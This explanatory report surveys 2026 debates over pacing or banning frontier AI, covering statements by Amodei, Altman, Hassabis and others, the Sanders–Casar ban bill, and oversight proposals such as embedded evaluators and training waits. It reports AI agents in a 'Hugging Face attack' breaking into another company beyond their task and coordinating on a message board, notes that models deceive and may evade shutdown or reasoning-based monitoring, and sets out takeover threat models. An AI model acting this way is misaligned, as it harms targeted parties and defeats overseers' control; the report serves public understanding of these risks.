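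He is probably right about laboratory research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted the time for things like safety rules and outside auditors, and that work could have started before any agent misbehaved. In June Amodei himself worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The best argument for waiting is his point about rules based on wrong guesses, but it only justifies avoiding detailed requirements, not delaying the hiring and training of inspectors.

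In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law on November 30 and described the belief behind his whole career in AI. He thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it. He therefore argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can make the whole industry safer, because its rivals copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

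Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

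Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, pressed Amodei on these reasons in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause by the United States alone but not against one that China also joined, and Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. He also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if they could not. Amodei's January essay does not explain these points either. In it, he argued that nobody has proved disaster inevitable, which does not show that developers know how to avoid it.

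According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Waiting puts a company at some disadvantage when its rivals don't have to, but six weeks is a small part of the year or two of delay that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

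### Altman moves from sharing power to limiting superintelligence

Altman's position has changed more than Amodei's. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. His company's *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) then suggested an agreed yearly limit on how fast frontier AI could improve. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval in advance would be disastrous.

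In the first half of 2026, Altman talked mostly about which people would hold power. In April, Altman (2026) raised the possibility in *Our principles* that a small group would hold it. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a note on the company's plans that included the line "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as its headline. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states the company's position that the world is safer when power is widely spread than when a few companies, governments or individuals hold it. OpenAI also said that powerful systems must stay under human control, as one of several commitments.

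After the Hugging Face attack, Altman began to emphasize human control of AI. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In August he repeated his earlier warning that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei's call to pace the frontier and told the UN Security Council that nobody should train a system without a strong case that people will be able to control it. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports both statements, as well as an early November post in which he wrote that the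 need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI. "I don't want to be a Labrador," Altman said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He meant that people could end up comfortable but unable to make decisions, invent things or shape their own future.

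On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that humans could lose control of AI even if it were perfectly aligned, so the industry needs limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman summed up the reasoning in a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reprinted: "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

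People could have very little say over an AI system even if it is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend. Suppose such a system runs a country's power grid and gives honest reasons for every decision, but the reasons are too complex for any engineer to follow. Officials could still switch it off, but they would have no way to tell when they should, so they would approve whatever it recommended and the system would control the grid in practice. This would not meet the international safety report's strict definition of loss of control, because people could take control back.

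Arguably, a perfectly aligned system would act only in ways people could check, if people wanted that, so the system Altman and Brockman describe would not be perfectly aligned. Their warning still matters in practice, because developers cannot yet assume they will get a perfectly aligned system. Brockman told interviewers that researchers now monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out, and that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on this kind of text.

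Altman and Brockman also gave a commercial reason for shared limits. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and it says it did so at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. If every company had to take the same precautions, the careful ones would not fall behind, which would serve OpenAI's interests as well as the public's.

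Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. He called the plan a high-level idea and said support for limits was "not a natural position" for him. He and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control, and asked other developers to promise the same, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In the same post, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The promise does not specify what evidence would make OpenAI stop.

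### Hassabis, Musk, Nadella and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said for years that the two main dangers are people who use AI to do harm and AI agents that get out of control as they act more independently. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said a slightly slower pace might help society get the transition right but would require coordination. In July he proposed a standards body for frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that industry would fund the body, the US government would oversee it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Hassabis therefore supports outside checks but, unlike Amodei, would not give a government agency the power to block models from the start.

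Elon Musk praised that plan and responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He has warned about AI for longer than any of his rivals, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 20%. He also differs from them on what would make AI safe. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said a machine that was as curious as possible about the universe would protect people because a universe with them is more interesting than one without them. An obvious weakness of this theory is that such a machine could still harm people, just as scientists experiment on mice they find interesting. Musk has also said that AI is coming whatever he does, and that he would rather take part than watch. That helps explain how he can support slowing down in principle while his company competes to build larger models.

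Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also praised Hassabis's plan, but he has said much less about machines escaping control. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' claims to have reached human-level AI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be faster economic growth. At Davos in 2026 he warned that the industry could lose public permission to use so much energy unless AI improved people's lives. His support for a standards body does not show that he shares Amodei's fears, because recognised standards would also make it easier for Microsoft to sell AI to cautious businesses.

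Nadella's colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, worries far more openly about controlling AI. In November 2025 he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within set limits and work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. He wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring explanation of how to keep a system safe when its makers design it to become ever smarter than people. He has since said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this depends on the company recognising the danger in its own product.

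### The July employee statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a joint request, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that the world might need more time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down on its own.

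The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at that point or say when anyone should use these tools. Several news reports missed this distinction, including one from CNN with a headline about employees calling for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

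Nolan reported that the statement had more than 1,200 signatures by July 29, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* put the total at 1,293. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also reported signatories from Microsoft and the French company Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment.

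The signatories gave varied reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody would stop alone. Zhao wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned that it would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

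The wording made this range possible. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing the time to slow down had come or endorsing a particular view of the risks. The statement is useful but limited evidence of what insiders think. It shows that many people who see unreleased models expect AI research to speed up, and that senior scientists at rival companies were willing to say so in public. But employees chose whether to sign, so the number of signatures does not show what share of the industry agrees. Signing also required little sacrifice, because nobody had to stop a project.

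Two months later, Amodei used the employees' phrase but went further. They had asked for a way to slow frontier AI development later, but he wanted to slow it now.

### What they share and where they part

Amodei, Altman and the employees all believe that companies cannot safely slow down one at a time. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so companies may need the government's help even if they all want to slow down. This belief helps explain why people who worry about AI keep building it. It also lets any one leader call for caution and carry on until the others agree. ANI cited a Washington Post report that leading companies had kept releasing more advanced models after the calls to slow down.

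They also agree that outsiders should test the most capable models before release and that the United States should lead. They disagree about how much to trust the US government. Amodei wants officials to have the power from the first day to block a model, but only over a few named dangers and with protection against political favouritism, because he thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. In the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies, but by November he was treating the role of governments as an open question.

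Amodei is the most insistent that democracies stay ahead of China. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he wants democracies to deny China advanced chips. He also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety. These two aims conflict, as do his wishes to slow down and to stay ahead. If American companies are a year ahead and spend two extra years on safety, they lose the lead unless China slows down too. Amodei would use export controls to hold China back while diplomats seek an agreement. Altman's forum would attract other countries by offering access to American models and markets, which gives China a reason to join but may not be enough to make it accept inspections.

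Amodei differs most from Altman and Brockman on where the danger comes from. He thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks very small, so what matters most is how well a company trains, tests and monitors its models. Altman and Brockman agree that this matters, but they think the gap between AI and people is dangerous in itself. If a model passed every test for hacking, weapons and disobedience but no human could follow its work, a company that had done the safety work could go ahead by Amodei's reasoning, while by Altman's it should wait until people could understand more of what the model was doing.

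No company has to choose between these views yet. Altman's first limit would depend on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour, an engineering question of the kind Amodei cares about. Amodei would let regulators block a model that passed a capability threshold if its safety had not improved to match. Neither man has said what level of capability is too high. OpenAI's task of defining that level is harder because an inspector can test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but there is no accepted scale for how much smarter than people it is. OpenAI suggests starting with a measure of how well a model predicts text, though Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies.

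## Who thinks the companies' proposals are too weak, and why?

Amodei and Altman want to keep building more capable AI within limits. Their strongest critics think nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown how to make it safe. These critics include famous scientists, employees of the frontier companies, evangelical leaders and several members of Congress.

### The argument for a ban

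The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend.
2. A superintelligence that does something else could kill or overpower everyone, and people might get no chance to correct the mistake.
3. Going more slowly gives researchers extra time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will solve the problem before superintelligence arrives.
4. So governments should forbid anyone to build it until researchers have shown that it is safe.

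The first step has support inside the companies. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

The critics disagree with Amodei mostly about the third step. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and companies agree to go half as fast, which makes it six. The slowdown works if researchers need five years to solve alignment, but it only delays the disaster if they need twenty. Nobody knows how long they need, so the critics want the law to set a condition for proceeding instead of a speed.

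Amodei accepts part of this, because he would let regulators block a model that fell short on safety. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably work out what dangers a model will pose. Amodei also suggests a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams quoted Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who thought this much too short and said that AI progress could still speed up dramatically under Amodei's plan.

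Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers train a model. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and whatever tendencies produced the good scores remain. The two compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply no energy. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would have strange aims that resembled the intended ones only during training. They argue that almost none of those aims would be best served by keeping people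 alive, and that the superintelligence would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers get only one real try, because engineers can test and correct a model while it is too weak to escape, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough. The two men compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair by hand once it has left.

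The analogy with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again, and evolution had no equivalent step. The argument about having one try is harder to answer, but it assumes a fairly sudden jump from models that people can contain to models they can't. If abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from failures that do limited damage, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. Many of the agents in that attack wrote that it fell outside their task and joined in anyway, so training had not reliably given them the intended goals. But that falls far short of showing that a more capable successor would kill everyone.

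Yudkowsky and Soares want restrictions as severe as the danger they predict. Yudkowsky thought the 2023 pause letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. He wrote in Time that governments should shut down large training runs worldwide and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In the book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, because these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used to train any model.

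### Hinton, Bengio and the odds of disaster

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but they are much less sure that building it would end in disaster. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Common Dreams reported his recent warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. He has also looked for ways to live with superintelligence. In August 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, since a baby is one of the few weaker beings that can control a stronger one.

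Bengio has said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would make predictions and explain them without pursuing goals of its own. It might also check the planned actions of companies' AI agents. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him considerably more optimistic. He therefore thinks the first step of the argument may stop being true, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this.

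Hinton's estimate, like Hubinger's, is a personal judgement. He has said that his published figure allows for colleagues who think the danger is smaller, and that it would otherwise be above 50%.

The figures also answer different questions. Hinton was talking about extinction within about thirty years when he gave his estimate in late 2024, while Hubinger's figure of over 10% covers a single decade. Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen if someone built superintelligence, whatever the chance that anyone does. Consider two people who each see roughly a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade:

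- The first thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.
- The second thinks there is only a 10% chance that someone builds it, but a 95% chance that it kills everyone. This gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

The first person might reasonably spend money on making superintelligence safer, while the second would want to make sure that nobody builds it. A single number doesn't show this difference. But these estimates do show that some people who know the technology well think the risk is far too large to ignore, though others with similar expertise think it is tiny.

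### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had absorbed this, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

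Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but Hubinger publicly agreed with him that people at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He was worried about a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

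Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he received any shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of the company's products. This makes his account more believable, but he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. His account is therefore better evidence of what staff believe than of whether the company has behaved recklessly.

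Coxon asked for agreements between companies to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Kanchwala in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, although a reader quoted by The Indian Express complained that he offered no solutions. He objected to a private company taking such a gamble at all, so no promise by Anthropic to compete more carefully would have fully answered his objection.

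### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the case for a ban into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced it on September 3, 2026, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to act. The bill covers three kinds of AI system, with different rules for each:

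| Kind of system | How the bill identifies it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Systems with "precursor characteristics" | Can, for example, deceive people, evade shutdown, help design weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train | Pause until a new federal department has staff and safety rules, then approval before release |

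The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which many of today's models arguably do already. The definition in the press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed people across most domains. That is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but someone still has to decide which domains count and whose performance is the standard.

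Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill's list of precursor characteristics includes the capacity to deceive humans, which researchers have already found in existing models. If regulators applied this part literally, they could ban many products that nobody regards as close to superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential in medicine. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it might let a company fix such a model instead of withdrawing it.

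The limit of 10²⁵ operations is easier to apply because companies can count operations before they know what a model can do. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in less than 12 days. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 exceeded the limit in 2023, so the pause would cover most frontier work. The head of the department would adjust the limit each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, these rules would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a safety fault.

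People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reported that the ban would also cover owning or funding superintelligence, and that the government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both are still in committee. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI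 praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill's chances improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, called for a pause and a ban on the new Congress's first day. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is too few to override a veto without Republican support, since an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil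 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Religious and cultural voices

Some religious leaders have objections to superintelligence that would remain even if engineers could control it. In a May 2025 open letter to Trump, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez praised AI tools for curing diseases but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people. They argued that building such machines raises theological as well as practical questions.

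Pope Leo XIV has been more concerned with what AI does to relationships and who controls it. In his message for the 2026 World Day of Social Communications, dated January 24, he warned about chatbots that imitate friendship and can shape people's emotions. He also objected to a handful of companies having so much influence over what people think. He did not ask for a ban in that message, and wrote that the task was to guide digital innovation, not stop it. A year earlier, under Pope Francis, the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* said that some researchers' fears that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival deserved serious attention.

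The historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the 2025 call for a prohibition and argued that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization". He also called superintelligence unnecessary because people could get the benefits they want from AI tools they can control.

Other critics think the fear of superintelligence distracts people from who owns AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger came from "technofascists". Like Leo, she worries about concentrated power, but her confidence about the technology is as hard to justify as Yudkowsky's. A ban on superintelligence would do little to address her concern, because governments and companies can already use AI to watch people.

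### Could a ban work, and what would it cost?

The companies mainly reply that a halt is infeasible, because a company or country that stops alone falls behind. But their leaders have said they might slow down together. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would join, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both remarks. A US law would remove part of the difficulty, since every American company would have to stop at the same time.

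A worldwide ban would be much harder to enforce. Sanders points to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite their mutual distrust. Inspectors could count missiles, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model. Inspectors could still track the advanced chips that large training runs need, because few companies make them. Tracking chips would become less useful as developers learned to train powerful models with fewer of them, so Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict research. Their version is more likely to work, but it would require governments to police what scientists study and publish.

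The companies also say a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits. After Ansari called for one, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Supporters answer that doctors and scientists could keep using specialised AI. That answer works well for the permanent ban but less well for the pause, which would also hold back general models that researchers use.

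As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would save 6 million lives a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide. That is about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. By this calculation, anyone who accepts Hinton's odds and thinks researchers would use the time well should favour the delay, but not someone who thinks the risk is negligible or that another year would do nothing to reduce it.

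The last objection is that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that the United States has a large enough lead over China to manage this risk. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls to support it. But their pause would begin in the United States without waiting for any other country to agree, so the United States would give up some of its lead while it negotiated.

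## What forms of outside oversight are proposed, and how would each work?

The Sanders–Casar bill would let a federal department stop a company from training or releasing a model. Most other proposals give outsiders less power, and under some, an inspector could only report a problem. Depending on the proposal, inspectors might see anything from a finished model for a week or two to the daily work inside a company.

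### Review by competitors

In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk told the Economist that the leaders of AI companies should meet to discuss safety and that rivals should test each other's models, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). He thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. He said competitors given "a week or two" to examine a model could point out problems, and that they had an incentive to keep each other honest.

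Rivals would know where to look for faults, because they build similar models. The reviews would also cost taxpayers nothing if each company used its own staff and computers. But a reviewer could only report faults, and the developer could release the model anyway. A company also profits when a rival's product is late, so it has a reason to exaggerate them, and two companies that keep reviewing each other might start to go easy on each other. A bigger problem is that a review just before release would have started too late to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face, which came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

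### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would work inside AI companies while models are still being trained. Dario Amodei's September essay describes teams from independent organisations, such as METR, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Huamani reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let them in.

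Frontier companies publish long safety reports, but they decide what goes into them. Amodei admitted this about Anthropic's reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with access inside the company could look at what it left out.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and a list of questions agreed with OpenAI. A permanent team could ask its own questions, and might have heard about the agents' message board in May, when one OpenAI team first noticed it.

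Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Until then, outsiders had to rely largely on what the companies themselves reported. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The finding is better evidence than a company's announcement, but other researchers still can't check it properly.

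Amodei models outside evaluation of AI companies on bank supervision. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors have a legal right to see records and can order a bank to change what it does. Evaluators invited by a company have neither power, and the company can withdraw the invitation. That is one reason Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators.

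Legal powers don't help if inspectors are slow to use them. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

Permanent teams would also need funding. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but that lasted only days. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please that company. The US agency that supervises national banks charges them fees set by regulation, so a bank can't stop funding a supervisor it dislikes. A similar levy could work for AI.

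### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis proposes a permanent organisation to write and run the tests. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can inspect, fine or expel firms.

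Hassabis's body would develop tests for abilities that matter to national security. According to Huamani, Hassabis wants industry to fund it because it would need "world-class technical talent" and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The concern about talent is a serious one, because frontier companies pay AI researchers far more than most government agencies can.

At first, developers would choose whether to submit a model before release. Axios reported that the reviews could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Until then, the body couldn't forbid anything, whereas brokers that deal with the public must follow FINRA's rules. A voluntary start would give the testers time to learn which tests work before anyone's product depends on them, but the least careful developers would be the most likely not to submit their models.

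Companies that fund a regulator may gain influence over it. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups would struggle. The federal government could limit the companies' influence by appointing the regulator's leaders and approving its rules. But it would then need officials who understand the tests, and Hassabis wanted industry money partly because such people are expensive.

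### Mandatory testing, with power to block

Amodei's plan of November 30, 2026 would put the government in charge from the start. Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it would publicly disclose serious incidents.
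2. Government agencies, or private testers with a government licence, would test and audit frontier models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold if its safety and security had not improved to match.

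According to Diario TI, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, because the federal law would set only a minimum. Mynavi News adds that even a company that obeyed the law would be liable for damage it caused through carelessness.

The regulator Amodei had in mind in June resembled the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it and can later ground a whole fleet. The November plan covers training and internal use as well as the release of finished models. This fits AI better because, unlike an aircraft design on paper, an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company while OpenAI was testing them.

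The aviation comparison has another weakness. Engineers know roughly how much force a wing must withstand, and they can test one by bending it until it breaks. Scientists have no equivalent test for whether a model will escape its makers' control. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but thinks regulators can't avoid disputed judgement calls, as he explains in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei would require a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company could then find out why regulators had ruled against it and challenge the decision, but regulators would still lack a test for loss of control.

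Amodei would let either officials or private companies do the testing. Private testers could hire quickly and compete to find better methods. But if developers chose and paid their own testers, they might look for lenient ones, so the government would have to inspect the testers too. The FAA had a similar problem when it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

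A mandatory test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found this weakness in a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The test would therefore bind companies only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with them. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private testing industry from nothing to inspect only about five frontier companies, since government testers might do that work faster.

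### The 60- to 90-day wait

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement. Today, as soon as a new model is ready, a company can use it to help build the next one. Amodei would make the company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. During that time, the company could use the new model for safety work, but not to make future frontier models more capable. He called the rule "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

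Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days. If it has to wait *w* days before using each one for research, the newest model is usable for (90 − *w*)/90 of the cycle:

- With a 14-day wait, it is usable for 76 of the 90 days, or about 84% of the time.
- With a 60-day wait, it is usable for 30 days, or about 33%.
- With a 90-day wait, it is never usable while it is still the newest, because its successor arrives on the day the wait ends.

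Research continues even in the last case, because the company can keep using the previous model, which is only one generation behind. The rule works like a control rod because it gets tighter as progress speeds up. If a better model arrived every 45 days instead, a 90-day wait would keep the company two generations behind.

A waiting period would probably delay advanced AI by much less than the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar effect on superintelligence, which they say is because the best model already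 in use is only slightly behind the new one.

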